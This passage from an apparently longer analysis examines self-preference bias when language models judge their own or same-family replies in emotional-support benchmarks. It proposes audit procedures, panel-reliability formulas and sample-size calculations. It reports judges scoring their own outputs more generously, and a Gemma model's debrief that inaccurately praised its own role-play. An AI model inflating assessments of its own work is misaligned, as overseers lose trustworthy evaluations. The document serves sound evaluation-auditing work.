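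Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly less self-preference when they revealed which model had written each answer. On 200 questions, the average fell from 1.24 positions to 1.15. But their labels were product names, and a model may not know which product it is, whereas the label "your own" would be clear. Their judges could also read whole answers, which already differed in style, while the judges of story selections had little information besides the labels.

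When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, judges rated a proposal as more novel and exciting, but slightly less feasible, if it was labelled as their own.

These results matter when a chatbot grades or revises its last message. If Dana asks, "Was that a good answer?", the conversation shows the message as the chatbot's own as clearly as a label would. The chatbot may then grade it more generously than it would grade the same text from an unnamed source. Hiding the source would remove the effect of the label but not the effect of a familiar style.

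### From medicine and code to emotional replies

None of the corrected measurements above comes from conversations in which someone wanted comfort. The results for code and mathematics are the least likely to carry over to them, because those results depend on outputs that definitely failed, and a reply to Dana rarely fails so clearly.

The medical results are more relevant to emotional replies, but they are mixed. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. This suggests that judges may be especially biased when scoring emotional replies, which depend heavily on tone. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5 gave itself a relative advantage of 4.6 points out of 100, which could easily change a ranking of leading models.

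Ansari and colleagues also had their eight models interview simulated patients. The average bias in ranking these conversations was 0.53 to 0.62 positions, about half the figure for written answers, and it didn't clearly change as the conversations grew from two turns to eight. Doctors mostly ask short questions in interviews, which may give a judge less style to prefer. Good emotional support often consists of short questions too.

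### Twenty models judging one another

*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the subject, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2024 or earlier. The 20 models helped create the test, wrote replies to interpersonal conflicts and then ranked one another. An earlier version of the paper (2024) explains that emotional intelligence suited this method because tests of it often allow more than one valid view.

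The council lets models judge their own replies but reduces the effect of any bias by using many judges. If each of the 20 members overrated its own reply by 2 points, every reply's average score would rise by 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 points, and the ranking would stay the same.

Family preference is harder to dilute. If one developer has four models on the council, and each overrates all four of their replies by 2 points, each of these replies gains 0.4 points. A model that is its developer's only entry gains 0.1 if it overrates itself by the same amount. This 0.3-point advantage for the larger family could decide the order of two similar models. Awuni and colleagues recommend against letting a family being tested dominate the panel of judges.

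In a user study, Zhao and colleagues found that the council's ranking was more consistent with human evaluations than any single judge model's. This is good evidence for using a panel, since the judges' individual quirks partly cancel out. It doesn't show how much any of the 20 judges favoured itself, because a judge can disagree with people for many other reasons.

A panel also can't correct a bias that all its members share. Pombal and colleagues combined the votes of five judges, each from a different developer, and GPT-5's self-preference ratio on code fell from 20 to 4. But where every model had failed a criterion, the judges still wrongly passed the same failures more often than chance would predict.

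*EigenBench*, a later scheme, applies a similar idea to models' values. Models judge one another's responses against written principles, and the method combines their judgments into a weighted consensus. Its developers also collected human judgments as a check, which any such scheme needs.

### Judge models and experts on empathy

A model can score its own replies fairly only if it can recognise a good reply, and the evidence that it can is fairly encouraging. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, June 2025) compared how three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 conversations in which one side described a problem and the other offered support. The raters answered 21 questions drawn from four sets of guidelines, such as whether the supporter had validated the other person's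 emotions or given unwanted advice.

Median agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. The crowdworkers' ratings were less reliable than the models'.

Gemini was somewhat worse than an expert, though still good enough to be useful. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the first compares one expert with another, while the second compares Gemini with the middle of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any single expert's. A fourth expert of the same standard would probably agree with that middle rating at nearly 0.7, higher than Gemini did.

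Agreement between judges also depends on what they are judging. The experts agreed well on whether a supporter gave advice (0.69) or encouraged the other person to say more (0.69), since both are easy to see in the text. They agreed much less on whether the supporter had demonstrated understanding (0.43). In the later "Lend an Ear" experiment, a judge model rated only 9% of participants as demonstrating understanding effectively, so that figure depends on one of the harder criteria to judge. Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with one another.

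However, people wrote all the supportive messages in these conversations, so none of the models was rating its own work. Gemini might rate a stranger's message to Dana nearly as well as an expert does and still rate its own messages too generously.

Researchers could test this by adding replies from the judge models and having the same experts rate them without knowing the source. They would then check whether each judge rates its own replies further above the experts' ratings than it does other replies. If the difference between a judge's rating and the experts' typically varies by about 1.2 points from one reply to the next, they would need roughly 90 of the judge's own replies and 90 others for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of half a point.

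## How to find and check self-rating cases in a benchmark

Self-rating is obvious when it is part of the design, as when a model states its confidence or fills in a trait questionnaire. It is easier to miss when the same person or model supplies a reply at one stage of a benchmark and rates it at another. Finding these cases mostly takes a list of who wrote and who rated the replies at each stage. For AttuneBench, that information is spread over the paper, its appendices and a public leaderboard.

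### The procedure

1. List every role and who filled it. Besides the evaluated models and the judge, include whoever wrote the scenarios, chose the questions, played the user, wrote the replies, filtered out bad items and supplied the answer key.
2. Compare the names, exactly at first and then by family. For people, use participant codes. For models, use the full version identifier, because developers reuse names.
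3. Mark every item on which roles overlap, and note which roles they are.
4. Compare the marked ratings with those of outside raters on the same items.
5. Recompute the scores without the marked items, and publish both versions.

One model can have several roles in a benchmark. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 49 models on emotional support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for four of the seven topics, proposed new scoring criteria and was the main judge. Writing scenarios doesn't by itself create a self-rating case, because a scenario isn't a reply. But if Claude tends to write scenarios that suit its own way of answering, related models could benefit from both the scenarios and its judging. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by having GPT-5.4 write the other scenarios and by checking their results with judges from other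 developers.

### The overlaps in AttuneBench

| Role | Who filled it |
|---|---|
| Held the conversations and supplied the key | 11 participants |
| Wrote the original replies and the alternatives | Eight chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Inflection |
| Wrote the third version of each reply | The participant |
| Suggested which yes-or-no questions to answer | GPT-4o mini |
| Predicted the participants' ratings | Eleven evaluated models, plus three annotators in the pilot |
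| Scored the evaluated models' own drafts | Mistral Large |

Matching people by code identifies the annotator who predicted their own answers. Matching models shows that Mistral Large scored its own drafts and that GPT-4o mini suggested questions about replies it had written.

The Mistral match shows why version identifiers are necessary. The public *Leaderboard* lists the judge as mistral-large-2512, while the paper cites a 2024 announcement for the evaluated model. The leaderboard includes a warning about possible bias in Mistral Large's scores, so the judge and the evaluated model are probably the same version. If they aren't, this is family overlap rather than self-rating.

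GPT-4o mini's double role affects more conversations but is probably less serious. It was the original model in 119 of the 200 conversations, far more than the 25 expected from an equal random draw among eight chatbots. In those 119, it picked a subset of 36 questions for describing its own replies. A model might pick questions on which it does well, such as whether the reply was polite, and leave out whether it gave advice too early. But participants could change the selection, and they supplied all the answers. Every evaluated model was also asked the same questions, so a skewed selection would distort the description of GPT-4o mini's replies more than the ranking of the models. Anyone with the interface logs could check how often participants added or removed questions, and whether they did so more often in those 119 conversations.

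### Family overlap between original and evaluated models

None of the eleven evaluated models held any of the original conversations, so none had to predict how a participant reacted to its own reply. But seven of them share a developer with a model that did. Of the 2,200 pairings of an evaluated model with a conversation, 380 (17%) involve a conversation held by another model from the same developer.

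Lubrano and colleagues tested whether this matters by calculating Pairwise Accuracy separately for each original model. The evaluated models ranked similarly whichever chatbot the participants had talked to, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. They also point out that Opus 4.6 scored 0.691 and 0.655 on conversations with Anthropic's two older chatbots, but 0.760 on those with GPT-4o. They conclude that there is no systematic family advantage and that "if anything the direction reverses".

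That comparison is selective. Both Opus models scored lowest on conversations with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo, which make up almost three-quarters of the benchmark. Over all conversations, Opus 4.6 averaged higher with Anthropic's chatbots (0.672) than with the others (0.635), so the direction doesn't reverse. Lubrano and colleagues also compare small groups, of six to 14 conversations each. If accuracy varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 0.105 difference between 0.655 and 0.760 has a margin of error of about 0.15.

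A raw difference isn't enough to answer the question anyway, because some chatbots' conversations may be harder for every model to predict. Four evaluated models (MiMo v2 Pro, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Large and Grok 4) aren't related to any of the original models, so their scores can be used to measure how hard each group of conversations is. The next table shows gaps calculated from the accuracies published by Lubrano and colleagues. A gap is the accuracy on a developer's own conversations minus the accuracy on all the others, in percentage points.

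| Evaluated models | Conversations with own developer's chatbots | Their gap | Gap for the four unrelated models | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (four models) | 13 | −1.2 | −5.6 | +4.3 |
| OpenAI (two models) | 155 | +4.7 | −4.8 | +9.5 |
| Google (one model) | 18 | −11.7 | +7.8 | −19.5 |

(The Anthropic row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The corrected gaps vary in direction, which supports the conclusion that there is no general advantage. But they are large, and an average rank correlation of 0.82 doesn't show them. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked eighth over the whole benchmark, but tenth and eleventh on the conversations with Google's two chatbots.

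A negative gap doesn't rule out favouritism either. The original model wrote two of the three replies in each comparison set, and the participant wrote the third. If Gemini 3.1 Pro favours text by other Gemini models, and participants usually preferred their own versions, that favouritism would lower its accuracy on Google's conversations. The low accuracy could also be chance, since it comes from one model and 18 conversations. A more direct test would be to count how often each evaluated model picks the original model's reply over the participant's, and compare that with how often the four unrelated models do so on the same pairs.

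Rescoring without the overlaps is hard here, because dropping only the overlapping combinations would leave models scored on different conversations, some easier than others. Only 14 conversations, those with Inflection's Pi, have no overlap with any evaluated model. On those 14, the top five models are the same as in the full benchmark, in a slightly different order, and the rank correlation with the full results is 0.80. So family overlap probably doesn't explain why the Opus models rank near the top. The lower half of the ranking is less certain, since Grok 4 moves from tenth to sixth.

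### Mistral Large as the judge of its own drafts

At each turn, every evaluated model drafts a reply before seeing the original one, and Mistral Large rates the draft for overall quality, emotional appropriateness, helpfulness and tone. Mistral Large also rated its own drafts, which averaged 0.796 and placed it eighth of eleven.

Mistral Large ranked itself eighth, which is little evidence for or against bias, because nobody knows where fair judges would have put it. The scores are close together, with Grok 4 at 0.795 and MiMo v2 Pro at 0.782. If Mistral Large had overrated itself by 0.02, roughly an eighth of a point on the seven-point scale, it should be tenth, and if it had underrated itself by the same amount, it should be fourth.

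Mistral Large's rank also changes with the test conditions. It ranked fourth for its drafts in a version of the test, run on 50 conversations, where models also record their reasoning. Its accuracy at predicting participants' preferences was 0.480 in that version, down from 0.517 in the main run.

The judge's score of 0.517 is a bigger concern than self-preference. Chance is about 0.5, so the only judge of the drafts could barely tell which of two replies a participant had preferred. It may be better at rating quality, which is a different task from predicting one person's choice. AttuneBench already has the data to check this. The developers could have each candidate judge rate the three replies that participants compared, then keep the judge whose ratings best match the participants' choices.

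The draft scores don't count towards the benchmark's overall score, so removing them doesn't change the headline ranking. Lubrano and colleagues label them as supplementary and supply a program, rejudge.py, that has other judges rate the saved drafts without rerunning the evaluated models.

### A figure that looks like self-preference

One sentence in the AttuneBench paper seems to report self-preference directly. The paper describes Opus 4.6 as the only model with a negative "HP Gap" (−0.021), meaning it slightly prefers the human-edited replies, while all ten others "favor their own draft".

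Lubrano and colleagues never define the HP Gap. In the procedure they describe, the evaluated models rank the original reply, the alternative and the participant's version, but never their own drafts. The figure therefore probably doesn't show that each model chose its own draft over the participant's version, though that is the natural reading. More likely, it compares how well the draft and the human version match the participant's stated preferences, with Mistral Large as the only judge. If so, Mistral Large scored ten models' drafts higher than the human replies, and only the result for its own drafts involves self-rating. Until someone publishes the formula, the figure shouldn't count as evidence that ten models favour themselves.

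### One judge and a self-review in EQ-Bench 3

The third version of EQ-Bench uses role-play instead of asking models to rate characters' emotions. The evaluated model plays a person in a difficult situation, such as a quarrel with a friend. Before it replies, it describes what it and the other person are thinking. A judge model then scores the transcript and compares it with other models' transcripts. According to the EQ-Bench leaderboard page, the comparisons cover eight criteria, including empathy, social dexterity and depth of insight, and only these comparisons determine the ranking.

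The default judge in EQ-Bench 3 is Claude Sonnet 3.7. Any score it gives itself is therefore a self-rating case, and any score it gives another Claude model is a family case. According to the benchmark's documentation, a single judge may be biased, and users can choose a different one.

The same documentation unintentionally includes an example of self-rating. To show how to compare two models, it prints a result in which Mistral Medium 3 scores 1273 and Mistral Large scores 1127, with Mistral Medium 3 as the judge. The confidence intervals, 1237 to 1308 and 1092 to 1163, are far apart, but they describe only the uncertainty in the ranking calculated from the judge's verdicts. Mistral Medium 3 may well be the better model, but this output can't show that, because a judge that always favoured itself would also produce narrow intervals.

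EQ-Bench 3 also has a less obvious kind of self-rating. After each role-play, the evaluated model writes a "debrief" on how well it did, and the judge reads this before scoring. EQ-Bench's *EQBench3 Report* on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, shows that a debrief can be wrong. The model played an employee who thinks the boss suspects them of stealing from the lunchroom. Its debrief criticised its replies as passive but praised the character for staying consistent throughout, even though the first reply wasn't in character. In that reply, the model mistook the instructions for a writing prompt and offered to help brainstorm.

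The judge wrote that the debrief showed "more insight than was demonstrated in the actual role-play", and gave the scenario 30.8 out of 100. It evidently took the debrief into account, but it isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the score. An honest debrief might earn credit for insight or draw attention to faults the judge would otherwise have missed, and a confident one might persuade the judge to give a higher score. Rescoring the same transcripts without the debriefs would measure the effect, and scoring one full run costs only about $1.50.

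### Judgemark's columns for self-bias and family bias

The developer of EQ-Bench also built *Judgemark*, a test for judges. An older version has each judge score creative writing by 19 models on 36 criteria. Its results table includes a column for self-bias, the difference between the score a judge gives its own writing and the expected score. A second column gives the same difference for other models in the judge's family.

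More benchmarks should copy these columns. Subtracting a predicted score is meant to allow for the chance that the judge writes well, though the page doesn't explain how the score is predicted. The page also warns readers to take both columns "with a grain of salt" because the sample is small. With only 19 pieces per model, a self-bias has to exceed almost half the standard deviation of the individual differences to be distinguishable from zero.

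The test uses fiction, and a model that rates its own short stories fairly may still overrate its own condolence messages. Checking this would require repeating the test with replies to people like Dana.

### Excluding the family, mixing the panel or judging again

The simplest remedy is to stop a judge from scoring models in its own family. This removes both self-preference and family preference, but it can put models from a lenient judge's family at a disadvantage. Suppose three judges score the same reply to Dana 5, 6 and 7, only because some are stricter than others. When each judge skips its own family, the reply averages 6.5 if it came from the strict judge's family but 5.5 if it came from the lenient judge's family. To avoid this, the benchmark has to adjust for each judge's strictness before averaging, or compare replies instead of scoring them.

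A mixed panel reduces self-rating bias without excluding any judge, but a small panel doesn't reduce it much. EQ-Bench 4, from 2026, uses three judges, so a judge that overrates its own reply by a point still raises the average by a third of a point, which is enough to change the order of models with close scores.

The make-up of a judging panel affects the results. Awuni and colleagues compared a reference panel, balanced across four model families, with a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, and 18.5% of outcomes changed. Not all of that is favouritism, because any change of judges alters some close decisions. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

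Their most extreme case turned out to have another cause. A panel consisting only of Gemma judges disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, which looks like severe family bias. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two replies, Gemma changed its verdict 78.8% of the time. Careless mistakes can't explain a figure that high. If a judge has a settled preference and reports it with probability *p* each time, independently, then:

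Chance of a different verdict after the swap = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If a judge ignores the order of two replies, swapping them should change its verdict no more than 50% of the time. A rate of 78.8% means that order influenced the judge. Under a simple model, the judge would have to pick the first reply about 88% of the time to reach that rate. Auditors should therefore show the judge every pair in both orders before attributing any result to model family.

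Judging again means giving the same saved replies to a different judge, and both AttuneBench and EQ-Bench 3 have tools for it. It is the most informative of the three remedies because it shows which scores depend on the judge, but it doesn't show which judge is wrong when two disagree.

Anthropic used Claude as the grader when it measured political bias in Claude and other models. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a second grading of 250 prompts by GPT-5. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, which belongs to neither grader's family. Inspection showed that they were applying different standards, because GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. So after regrading with a second model, somebody has to read a sample of the replies on which the graders differ most.

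For AttuneBench, the practical approach is to have several models from different developers rejudge the drafts, adjust for how strict each judge is, and then leave out each judge's ratings of its own family. Excluding a judge's own family is easier in EQ-Bench 3 because its ranking comes from comparisons between models. A Claude judge could still compare two models from other developers, and another judge could handle every comparison involving a Claude model.

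### Why a panel can share a bias

A panel can't average away a bias that all its judges share, and high agreement among them is no protection. Huang and colleagues report correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 for five judges from different families individually, but 0.84 for the panel as a whole. A standard formula for the reliability of an average gives almost exactly this result:

Reliability of the panel = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

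For *k* = 5 judges with an average correlation of *r* = 0.51, the formula gives a reliability of 0.84. It counts all agreement as reliability, whether the agreement comes from the quality of the replies or from a shared bias toward tidy lists. Adding more judges of the same sort would bring the figure closer to 1.

The same benchmark's scores agreed much less with human ratings of human support conversations. The correlation was only about 0.40, or 0.15 by a measure that handles tied scores better. This is weak evidence against the panel, because the human ratings were the supporters' self-ratings and clustered near the top of the scale. But it means that no solid human result supports the 0.84.

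Shared errors also limit how much a larger panel can help. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. The arithmetic behind such a result is simple:

Effective number of judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the judges' errors. If *r* is 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than 2.3.

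Some corrections use the panel of judges as the standard. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) adjusts each judge's scores to reduce disagreement with the others. This helps when one judge favours its own responses unusually strongly. But the method increases agreement by design, and if the consensus is wrong about what comforts people, it makes a more accurate judge's scores worse.

Collecting some human ratings makes it possible to check for self-rating bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) compares nine judges' ratings with expert human annotations on more than 5,000 prompts and replies, and finds that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own replies and those of other models in their families. Human ratings can also correct a known bias. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, describes a statistical correction fitted to a small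 amount of human-labelled data, which gave more accurate estimates than any of the voting schemes the group tried. For emotional replies, the best raters are the people who were in the conversation, though a few hundred ratings by careful outsiders would be much better than none.

### How many items an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Mistral Large overrates its own drafts. For each conversation, the auditor takes Mistral Large's score for its own draft minus the outside judges' average for that draft. Then the auditor subtracts the same difference for a draft by another model. This removes the quality of the drafts and Mistral Large's general strictness, and leaves one number per conversation. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real bias:

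Items needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ bias)²

If the numbers have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes (2.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1)², or about 71 conversations. Detecting a bias half that size would take four times as many.

The table reverses the calculation to show the smallest bias reliably detectable at each sample size, again using a standard deviation of 0.3. The figures for the smallest samples are slightly too low.

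| Items | Example of a sample this size | Smallest detectable bias |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | AttuneBench conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.32 |
| 19 | Pieces of writing per model in Judgemark | 0.19 |
| 44 | Scenarios in the EQ-Bench 3 report on Gemma | 0.13 |
| 71 | The worked example | 0.10 |
| 200 | All AttuneBench conversations | 0.06 |

The last row is correct only if the conversations are independent, but 11 people held all 200, and three of them held 128. Conversations with the same person tend to resemble one another. If the numbers for two conversations with the same person correlate at just 0.05, the 200 carry as much information as about 78 independent ones, and the smallest detectable bias rises to almost 0.10.

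All eleven models' draft scores lie between 0.69 and 0.84, so a bias of 0.1 would span about two-thirds of the range. A bias of 0.02 would move Mistral Large from eighth place to tenth. Detecting it would take about 1,770 independent conversations if the standard deviation were 0.3, but only 197 if it were 0.1. An auditor should therefore rejudge twenty or thirty conversations first to estimate the standard deviation. If AttuneBench turns out to be too small to show whether its judge scores itself fairly, the sensible choice is to replace the judge.
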